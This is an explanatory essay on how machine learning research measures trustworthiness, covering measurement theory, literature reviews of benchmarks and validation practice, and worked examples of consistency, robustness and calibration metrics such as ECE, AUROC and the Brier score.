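# How machine learning papers measure trustworthiness, and how far the measures disagree

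## From the word "trustworthy" to a number

Researchers use "trustworthiness" to mean the properties of a machine learning system (a program that learns its behaviour from data) that would justify relying on it for a given purpose. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so researchers measure a proxy, a related quantity that they can compute, such as how often the model repeats its own answer or how often its statements are true. Different researchers choose different proxies and attach the same word to them, so two papers that describe a model as "trustworthy" may be reporting unrelated things.

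### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever the person relies on. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) calls an AI system trustworthy if it has properties that justify trusting it. Either can exist without the other, since people sometimes rely on systems that fail them and reject systems that would have served them well.

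Both notions also need an object, meaning something that the trusted party is trusted to do. Toreini and colleagues, drawing on research about trust inside organisations, reject "A trusts B" as too simple and prefer statements of the form "A trusts B to do X, when Z pertains". Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call the X a contract, which is any stated behaviour that the user counts on. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The word "trustworthy" therefore has no definite meaning without a contract, since the same model can be trustworthy for one (do not discriminate by race) and not for another (diagnose correctly).

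Jacovi and colleagues add a test for whether trust is warranted, which is whether it would fall if the model got worse. Suppose a user trusts an accurate model because it has a polished interface. If someone quietly degraded the model's predictions, the user would still trust it. The trust is unwarranted, even though the model happens to deserve it, because the model's accuracy didn't cause it.

Psychologists use the term perceived trustworthiness for a person's judgement of how trustworthy a system is, which lies between the system's actual trustworthiness and the person's trust in it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes how people form this judgement. They cannot inspect actual trustworthiness, so they rely on cues such as an accuracy figure in the manual, a brand name, a colleague's recommendation or a human-like manner. Only some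 of these cues track actual trustworthiness; a developer can give any system a human-like manner, however badly it performs. People's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they judge or feel, since a nurse short of time may follow a system's advice without trusting it.

Actual trustworthiness depends on the user too. Schlicker and colleagues imagine users judging a diagnostic system by whether it will do better than they would. A novice might reasonably accept 85% accuracy where an expert would want 95%. Or suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both require a system to classify melanoma correctly 90% of the time. If it manages 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the first patient. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that actual trustworthiness is always subjective in this sense, while many other writers call it an objective attribute.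 The disagreement looks smaller once someone states the contract. People may differ over which standard to apply, but whether a system meets a given standard for a particular patient is a question of fact.

Papers do not yet agree on terms. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that the literature uses "trustworthiness" both for the attribute and for the user's perception of it, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the attribute "actual trust". The term "calibrated trust" can also confuse readers. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) defines it as a level of trust that matches the system's trustworthiness, so it describes a person and is unrelated to the calibration of a model's confidence.

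### Construct, task, metric, claim

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or political ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' methods, known as measurement theory, into the study of machine learning. In measurement theory, the abstract property is called a construct, and the choices that turn it into a number are its operationalization. Someone who operationalizes socioeconomic status as income, for example, assumes that a wealthy artist with a low income has low socioeconomic status.

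*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, divides the process into four parts. For GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the construct (which the review calls the "phenomenon") is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key, and the claim is that a model with a high score can reason mathematically. The score is useful only as evidence for that claim. As Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, users and policymakers care whether a model can do mathematics because that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

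Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a language model is trustworthy for triage. The model reads each emergency patient's intake note and proposes one of five urgency levels, along with a confidence score and a one-sentence explanation.

The staff first have to say what they mean by "trustworthy". A doctor may mean that the model never sends a critical patient to the waiting room, a manager that it agrees with the nurses and saves time, and a patients' representative that it does no worse for people who speak little English. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this as a separate stage, in which a broad "background concept" becomes an explicit definition, and complain that machine learning researchers tend to skip it and go straight to building the test. They keep it separate partly so that more people can take part, since nurses and patients can argue about a definition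 but few of them can argue about a scoring script. Suppose the hospital defines a trustworthy model as one that "proposes a level at least as urgent as a senior doctor would".

For the task, the hospital takes 1,000 of last year's notes, along with the level that the duty nurse assigned to each. This already changes the construct, because the task uses the nurse's judgement, which is the one in the records, instead of the senior doctor's. It also uses last year's patients instead of next winter's.

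The metric is the share of notes for which the model and the nurse chose the same level. It gives a sprained ankle placed one level too high the same weight as a heart attack placed three levels too low, although the definition covered only the second kind of error.

If the result is 91%, the hospital can claim that the model matched the duty nurse on 91% of a sample of last year's notes. To claim that the model is trustworthy for triage, the hospital would also have to show that none of those substitutions matters.

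Jacobs and Wallach describe models that American health-care providers used to choose patients for programmes of extra support, which were meant for people with the greatest care needs. Many of the models used cost as the measure of need. But Black and white patients with similar needs had different access to care, so their costs differed. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health, so more accurate predictions of cost would not have fixed the problem.

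### Four properties the hospital might measure instead

Agreement with the nurse is one proxy among many. Papers on trustworthiness commonly turn to four others.

Stability is how little a system's behaviour changes between identical runs or when inputs or conditions change. A stability test would show the hospital whether a typing error in the note can change a patient's urgency level, but not whether that level is right. A model that sends every patient to the waiting room is perfectly stable, even if some of them need urgent care.

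Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibrated confidence would help the hospital decide which cases need a doctor's second look, but only if it varies between cases. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every case is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40% of cases it gets wrong.

Factuality means that the model's statements agree with facts about the world. If the model writes that a certain drug can cause chest pain, a factuality check tests whether that is true. Every sentence could pass even if the model assigned the wrong urgency level or left out the one fact that mattered, such as the patient's use of blood thinners.

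Explanation faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what led the model to its output. An explanation may cite chest pain when the output actually depended on the word "ambulance" in the note, and a doctor who knew this would treat the model's advice differently. But an explanation can faithfully describe a bad decision, and confirming that it is faithful doesn't improve the decision.

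### Reading agreement between measures

Measurement theory offers two kinds of evidence on whether such proxies measure what they are named for. Convergent validity is evidence that measures meant to capture the same construct agree. For example, two tests of factuality should rank models in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not merely track some other construct. According to Jacobs and Wallach, two measures should correlate only to the extent that their constructs are related. If a factuality test ranked models in the same order as a mathematics exam, there would be reason to doubt that it measured factuality.

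The usual statistic for comparing rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. Here are five invented models, ranked from best (1) to worst (5) on three measures.

| Model | Factuality test 1 | Factuality test 2 | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation between two columns is calculated from the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. With n models it equals 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (n³ − n), which for five models is 1 − (sum / 20). A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The two factuality tests differ by one place on four models, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Between factuality test 1 and calibration the sum is 22 and the correlation is −0.1, so knowing one order barely helps in guessing the other.

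With only five models, a high rank correlation can arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, eight (one in fifteen) would correlate with a given order at 0.8 or more. Ranks also don't show how well any model performs. Two tests that ranked all five models identically would correlate perfectly even if every model were dangerously wrong about medicine.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as pass and fail. Suppose the hospital passes the top three models on each measure. The same three models pass both factuality tests, so kappa is 1, even though the rank correlation was 0.8. For factuality test 1 and calibration, the result is the same on A, C and D, or 60% of the models. But two measures that each pass 60% of models would agree on 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 for joint passes, plus 0.4 × 0.4 for joint failures). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible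 agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17.

The correction for chance is largest when one category is rare. If two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 triage notes as dangerous and only 3 of the flags coincide, they agree on 86 notes, but their kappa is only 0.22. For comparison, three coauthors of the review by Mehrotra and colleagues independently coded a quarter of its papers and reached an average kappa of 0.62.

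High agreement doesn't prove validity either. COMPAS, a program used in American courts to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts an arrest as a crime. Jacobs and Wallach observe that its scores would probably correlate with those of any other program that does the same, and that this would give a false sense of security, since both programs would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of people who had committed no crime.

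### Three sources of divergence

Two measures may disagree because they measure different properties. Calibration and factuality, for example, can rank models differently even when both are measured correctly. Psychologists call it a jingle fallacy when one name covers several things, and a jangle fallacy when one thing has several names; Hanfstingl and colleagues (2024) trace the terms to Thorndike in 1904 and Kelley in 1927. A recent example of the jingle fallacy comes from tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), researchers have treated different evaluators as interchangeable measures of "success", although handling the task, respecting the policy and making the right decision about whether to commit to an action are distinct attributes. The remedy in such cases is to name each property and report its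 number separately.

Two measures of the same property can also define it differently, as in the dispute over COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues called it unfair because it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, its developer, called it fair because Black and white defendants scored as high risk reoffended at the same rate. Both calculations could be correct. Mathematicians have since shown that no such system can satisfy both definitions when the two groups' underlying rates of reoffending differ. More data cannot settle such a disagreement, which Jacobs and Wallach regard as a disagreement about values expressed in mathematical terms. "Stable" is similarly open to interpretation, since it could mean stable when a nurse misspells a word or stable when the hospital starts admitting children.

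Measures that target the same thing, specified in the same way, may also disagree because at least one of them contains error. Each reading of a person's height with a ruler is the true height plus some error. Averaging many readings removes random errors but not systematic ones. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging even a million profiles would not remove the error. As an example of an unreliable measure, Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year. Random error also weakens correlations between measures. Two instruments that measure the same quantity would correlate at only about 0.5 if their errors were independent and each varied as much as the quantity itself.

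A low correlation alone does not show which of the three is at work. Wallach and colleagues suggest holding the definition fixed. If two instruments implement the same explicit definition and still disagree, the instruments are at fault. If the definitions also differ, the disagreement could come from the definitions, the instruments or both. In machine learning, the two are seldom easy to separate. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, observe that researchers often underspecify their constructs, and that few if any benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as a reference for others. They also warn against reading every weak correlation as a failure, and give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs that need not correlate with one another, so pulse belongs in the score even if it predicts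 colour poorly.

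## What reviews of the literature find

Several teams have studied how researchers use the word "trustworthy" by searching for papers, discarding those that fail an inclusion rule, and coding the rest by answering a fixed list of questions about each one. These reviews can show habits and omissions, such as how many papers define the property they measure, but they can't show whether the measures disagree on real models. Twenty papers could define robustness in twenty ways and still rank the same models in nearly the same order, and checking this would require running all twenty tests.

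### What the word covers

Mehrotra and colleagues searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They found 241 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" outside the reference list, and removed six extended abstracts. To stay in the review, a paper had to contribute to understanding the trustworthiness of an algorithmic system, and had to treat trustworthiness as part of what it measured, as something its results affected or as a main theme of its discussion. The reviewers excluded literature reviews, and papers that discussed the need for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it. This left 43 of the 235 papers (18%).

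The reviewers sorted the ideas of trustworthiness in these papers into seven themes:

- transparency about how a system works and how certain its outputs are
- benchmarks, audits and compliance with rules
- how human-like the system seems to the people who use it
- ethical considerations, including fairness and respect for what the user intends
- effects on society, including regulation and accountability for harm
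- justified reliance on a system that is reliable and technically robust
- an established definition, taken from a standards body or from an older model of trust, such as one by Mayer and colleagues in which a trustworthy party has ability, benevolence and integrity

Some papers come under two themes, and a single system could satisfy all seven themes. But Mehrotra and colleagues see a tension between transparency and technical robustness. On the robustness view, a reliable system would be trustworthy even if nobody could see how it works, but it would be suspect on the transparency view. Only three papers fall under justified reliance, including the one by Jacovi and colleagues that supplied the idea of a contract.

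The reviewers also checked the papers against the dimensions of trustworthiness listed by ISO, the international standards body. Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, robustness in 4, and safety and reliability in 3 each. About two-thirds of the papers in the original search came from a conference with "accountability" and "transparency" in its name, and in the rest of machine learning the order is nearly reversed. The counts are therefore not good evidence that researchers in general care about openness and neglect whether systems work.

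In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University used a classifier to identify about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021. They then searched the titles and abstracts for 13 keywords, drawn mainly from the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and found at least one keyword in 322,209 papers. The five most frequent were reliability, robustness, safety, security and bias. Accountability, transparency, fairness and explainability were among the five least frequent. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and 276 mentioned accountability.

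Part of that gap comes from words with more than one meaning. The Georgetown team read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. Over half of the "reliability" papers used the word as NIST does, but about a third were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. "Security" mostly referred to the use of AI in security research, and eight papers mentioned it only in passing, for example as food security. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers meant a technical component of a model, as in "weights and biases", rather than discrimination. Most of the "robustness" papers did use the term to evaluate a proposed method, but they often claimed only that the method was more robust than some alternative, which doesn't show whether it is robust enough for a hospital to use.

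Toney-Wails and colleagues also read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms recurred in all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The team found broad agreement in how the documents use these terms, with some differences in detail. Canada treats fairness as a matter of procedure, including an impartial decision-maker and the right to hear the reasons for a decision, while the other four countries refer to discrimination. Australia includes the public among those who should receive explanations, and Japan leaves who should receive them to be decided case by case. The team thought these differences could be overcome.

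This is evidence against the view that researchers' use of the terms is purely confused, as is a report from the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Working with the same 322,209 papers, CSET concluded that researchers use most of the keywords in line with NIST's intent. Researchers and governments differ more clearly in which terms they emphasize. Of the six terms that the governments share, only security is among the five that researchers use most, and researchers often use it with a different meaning.

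The agreement among the five governments may not extend to other countries, because the Georgetown team chose its countries from among close American allies. Agreeing on a principle is also much easier than agreeing on how to measure it. All five governments could endorse fairness without choosing between the two definitions that divided the developer of COMPAS and its critics.

### What the papers measure

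Mehrotra and colleagues grouped the measures in the 43 papers they reviewed into nine kinds, only some of which describe the AI system.

| Kind of measure | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scales | Questionnaires about how far participants trust a system | The user |
| Reliance | How often a participant's answer agrees with the system's | The user |
| Interviews and surveys | Opinions of experts or of the public | Users and citizens |
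| Technical metrics | Precision and recall; faithfulness scores for explanations | The system |
| Documentation | Model cards, which summarise a model's data, uses and test results | What the developer discloses |
| Impact and values | Lists of possible harms; ethical charters | The organisation and society |
| Monitoring | How closely the user keeps checking the system | The relationship between user and system |
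| Communication style | Role-play and other human-like features | The system's manner |
| Institutional setting | Legal or organisational assurances | The surroundings |

Precision is the share of the cases a system flagged that it was right to flag, and recall is the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag. Both are forms of accuracy. Of the four properties that the hospital considered earlier, the reviewers' list of measures includes only explanation faithfulness, and only for one paper. Calibration is not on the list, although many other machine learning papers study it.

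Mehrotra and colleagues object that the field conflates measures of trust, such as rating scales and reliance, with measures of trustworthiness. The 43 papers they selected also use the word "trustworthiness" in different senses. One concerns China's social credit system, which judges the trustworthiness of people.

In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed methods for evaluating trustworthy AI. They examined 392 papers, found through Google Scholar and the references of other papers, and based their findings on the 34 that were relevant. They divided the methods into four classes. Conceptual methods are high-level frameworks that lack implementation details or that nobody has tested. Manual methods are mostly questionnaires. Automated methods compute a score from the system or its data, and semi-automated methods add a human decision, such as where to set a threshold.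 Conceptual methods were the most common. The automated ones mainly measured fairness, for which researchers already had formulas. Even papers that covered similar industries and used similar methods applied different criteria.

In a companion survey, *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) examine what such methods take into account. They began with 971 search results and drew on 63 publications, which they organised by the European Union's seven principles for trustworthy AI. They found many metrics for fairness, few for transparency, and none for the transparency of a system's outcomes. They suggest that an assessor could instead check whether the system comes with a common explanation tool. They also report that researchers often judge transparency by whether users trust the system more.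 Both are weak proxies, since a tool's explanations can reassure users without being faithful to how the system works.

Most papers also seem to focus on one property. Only 12% of the Georgetown team's keyword papers mentioned more than one of the 13 terms in the title or abstract, though searching the full texts would presumably raise that figure. A paper that measures only robustness cannot show how improving it affected other properties.

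### Whether anyone checks the measure

In the review of ethics conferences, 34 of the 43 papers reported no verification or validation. Mehrotra and colleagues define verification as producing evidence that a system has the stated properties, and validation as doing so under real conditions of use. In their discussion, they put the share of papers with neither at "nearly half", but 34 of 43 is 79%. Counting all 43 papers is a little unfair, because about a third are normative, and nobody expects a philosophical argument to include a validation study. Even if all of those were among the 34, about 20 of the remaining 29 would have reported no check. Of the nine papers that did report one, five used surveys, which are better at measuring what people believe about a system than what it does.

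The largest of these reviews to cover technical conferences is by Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers from six leading venues for machine learning and language research. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They then used the language model GPT-4o mini to screen out off-topic papers, which left 522. From these, 29 experts selected and coded 445 that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

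Of the papers, 78.2% defined the construct they set out to measure, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the construct has many possible definitions or no clear one. This leaves only about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks for alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values) often had contested definitions, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example.

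Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented some evidence that their benchmark was valid, though a paper could meet this criterion merely by arguing that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar constructs, which is the first step towards establishing convergent validity.

Only 16.0% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving these out matters most when scores are close. On a benchmark of 200 questions, luck alone could easily give one model 83% and another 80%, and a paper without error bars would still rank the first above the second.

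These figures describe benchmarks in general. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the papers, while alignment accounted for 8.1%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* is a later review that is more closely related to trustworthiness and draws on both technical and ethics conferences. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 benchmarks meant to help prevent or reduce harm from AI, including some that their creators present as tests of trustworthy AI. Their review partly meets the need for the wider survey that Mehrotra and colleagues call for, but it covers safety benchmarks, not every paper that uses the word "trustworthiness".

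Only 38% of the 210 safety benchmarks grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and 34% stated which risks they left out. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass rate or failure rate, which counts a rude remark and a recipe for a weapon as one failure each unless the benchmark also grades severity. Only 36 benchmarks graded severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades. Yu and colleagues found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, but typically with a disclaimer. This may help explain why so few benchmarks in the broader set calculate uncertainty, even though researchers are well aware of it.

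Yu and colleagues also show that similar refusal rates can correspond to very different levels of exposure to harmful content. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 81% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 85% of those concerning violence or extremism. But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content was far more common, at 5.9% against 0.8%. Multiplying the share of requests the model didn't refuse by how often each subject comes up gives about 115 exposures per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism, roughly a tenfold difference. The reviewers offer this only as an illustration, since the conversations are not a representative sample. The calculation also leaves out severity.

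### How far to trust the counts

A percentage in a review depends heavily on how the reviewers searched for papers. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make models understandable to people. With a second search, they picked out 253 whose titles or abstracts used phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user interview". They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations on people. The title's figure comes from dividing 128 by 18,254, which gives 0.7%.

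Suh and colleagues never read the other 18,000 papers, and their search phrases were narrow. The phrases paired words like "user" with "test", "feedback" or "interview", but not with "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". They reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The error may be larger, since they cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. That is nearly thirty times their own figure. Their result for the papers they did read is sounder. Of those 237 papers, 109 (46%) used the language of human testing in the title or abstract but reported no such test of their method.

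Coders also disagree about what they read. The three who coded the ethics papers raised their kappa from 0.62 to 0.91 over about two months of discussion and recoding. A newcomer with the same instructions, but without those discussions, might agree with them less often. Most of the 445 benchmarks were each judged by a single expert. When Bean and colleagues had 46 papers coded twice, the average agreement was 0.524 on a variant of kappa that treats all answers as equally likely by chance.

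Some of the disagreement comes from the categories themselves. In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, two reviewers independently assigned each paper to one main category. They agreed on 226 papers, or 86% (kappa 0.812). The largest group of disagreements, 12 of the 36, was over whether a paper was about behaviour or safety. After a week, the first reviewer recoded 85 of the papers and gave 73 the same label as before. That is also 86%, although the 85 deliberately included all the papers that the reviewer had found harder to classify.

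One group of researchers reported the same material in two ways. *Trust Issues* reports that nearly two-thirds of the highly cited "bias" papers use the word in its technical sense, while CSET describes researchers as evenly split between that sense and unfair discrimination. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their counts as indicative, which is sensible advice for all of these reviews, though some findings are more reliable than others. Coders can see fairly easily whether a paper includes a statistical test, and only 16.0% did, so they would have to have missed a great many tests to change the conclusion. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes more judgement, and another set of experts might well have put the share some way above or below 47.8%.

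## How stability and calibration are calculated, and why neither implies accuracy

A system can score better than another on stability and calibration but be less accurate. For example, two invented systems answer the same 100 questions. System A gets 60 right, gives the same answers on every run, and always states 60% confidence. System B has a 90% chance of getting any question right on any run, and always states 99% confidence. B would be more useful for most purposes, but A scores better on both consistency and the most widely used measure of calibration.

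### Consistency and robustness

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures outcome consistency by giving an AI agent each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. The formula is based on variance. When a result can only be success or failure, its variance is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The experiments use five runs per task, so a task scores 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four or one, and 0.04 for three or two.

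System A succeeds every time on 60 questions and fails every time on 40. Repeated errors raise the score as much as repeated successes do, so all 100 questions score 1 and A's consistency is 1. For System B, p is 0.9 on every question, so its consistency is 0.8², or 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues, who found that agents' reliability has improved much less than their accuracy, score failures this way because an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one that has a 60% chance on every task. The formula gives the first agent 1 and the second 0.04. But users benefit from this consistency only if they can find out which tasks the agent fails, and they can't learn that from A's confidence, which is always 60%. B's inconsistent errors are also easier to fix than A's consistent ones. If B's errors on separate runs are independent, taking the majority answer from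 five runs would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 99%, while the same procedure would leave A at 60%.

Outcome consistency measures only whether runs agree in success or failure, so a system that gave a different wrong answer on every run would score 1. Rabanser and colleagues add two separate measures, one for whether an agent takes the same kinds of action on each run and one for whether it takes them in the same order. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests on the next. It scores 1 for the kinds of action but 0.5 for their order, because turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps.

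They describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but accuracy limits how low the consistency score can be. A system with 90% overall accuracy cannot score below 0.64, so B is as inconsistent as its accuracy allows. At 50% accuracy, the score can be anything from 0 to 1. The minimum is also 0.64 at 10% accuracy, so a high score may mean only that a system nearly always fails.

A small number of runs inflates the score too, on average by 4p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs. With five runs per question, B would average 0.71, and a system with an even chance on every question would average 0.2 even though its true consistency is 0. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. The published scores are also not comparable with those in an early version of the paper, which misstated the calculation.

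Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, and cap the result at 1. To change the conditions, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and altered details such as the order of fields in a database's reply. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%. An agent that stays at 20% scores 1. The ratio can also miss large changes in behaviour. If rewording made an agent get 40 of the 60 questions it had answered correctly wrong, and the 40 it had got wrong right, 80 of its 100 results would change and its robustness would still be 1.

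### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

A third system, C, gets the same 60 questions right on every run, as A does, but its confidence varies between questions. It states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and states 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) identifies 82 calibration metrics, of which expected calibration error (ECE) is among the most common. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. The gap in each bin is the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. B's answers also fall into one bin, so its ECE is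 that bin's gap, 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09. C's answers fall into two bins with no gap in either, so its ECE is 0.

AUROC measures how often right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones. C's 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the two are tied in 750. Ties normally count as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so C scores (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81. Every pair is a tie for A and B, so both score 0.5. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, so A and B would score 0 under it. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If C stated 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would stay at 0.81 while its ECE rose from 0 to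 0.385.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each of A's right answers contributes (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and each wrong one contributes 0.6² = 0.36, so its score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Each of B's right answers contributes 0.0001 and each wrong one contributes 0.9801, for a score of about 0.098. C's score, calculated the same way, is 0.15.

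| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Consistency (higher is better) | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.098 | 0.15 |

A has a perfect ECE because it always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Lane lists this loophole first among seven drawbacks of ECE. A classifier can also end up doing this by accident. In *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, Fujisawa and Futami (2025) trained a classifier with a penalty for complexity. When they made the penalty extremely large, the classifier gave every case the overall rate, and its calibration error approached zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a highly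 accurate system can also get a low ECE by always claiming certainty. If it is right 97% of the time, its ECE is only 0.03, although its stated confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore supplements ECE with AUROC, which would distinguish A from C.

### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score splits into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Take a bin in which the system always states confidence p and is right with frequency q. The average squared error there is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the squared calibration gap. Averaged over all bins, the second term equals a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy, minus the average of (q − a)². The result is

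Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability error is the average of (p − q)², the square of the gap that ECE measures in each bin. "Reliability" here has a much narrower meaning than in the title of Rabanser and colleagues' paper. Resolution is the average of (q − a)², which measures how far each bin's accuracy is from overall accuracy. It is high when a system's confidence separates the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. Uncertainty is a(1 − a).

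| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability error | 0 | 0.0081 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0981 | 0.15 |

C beats A because it has better resolution. B beats A only because of the uncertainty term, since neither A nor B can separate right answers from wrong ones and B is worse calibrated than A.

That term is the same for weather forecasters who face the same weather, but it varies between language models, because each one forecasts whether its own answers are right. Lane's description of the term as inherent to the data and unrelated to the classifier therefore doesn't apply to them. A more accurate model has an easier forecasting problem, but so does a very inaccurate one, because a(1 − a) is the same for 10% accuracy as for 90%. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) describes a Llama 3 model whose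 accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Chinese fell to 23.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while its confidence averaged 23.2%. A model that stated that average every time would have a Brier score of about 0.18, better than A's.

In the agent study, Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall measure of an agent's predictability. A would score 0.76 and B 0.90, and the difference would reflect accuracy, which they set out to exclude.

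ECE can also change with accuracy alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider models that all state the same confidence q for every answer. For a model with accuracy a, ECE is the gap between a and q, and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If the models are overconfident and q is above 0.5, both scores improve as accuracy rises, even though the stated confidence stays the same. In 40 comparisons, each of two real models on one dataset, differences in accuracy and in ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

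One of their remedies is to reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Bringing B down to 60% would mean counting each wrong answer four times and each right answer two-thirds of a time. B's Brier score would then be 0.39, worse than A's. Yang and colleagues often found such reversals among real models. But reweighting penalizes a model whose confidence correctly reflects its higher accuracy. A system that was right 90% of the time and always reported 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.30 after the same reweighting. Yang and colleagues recommend reading the reweighted result together with two others, one from the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and one from having both models judge the same set of answers.

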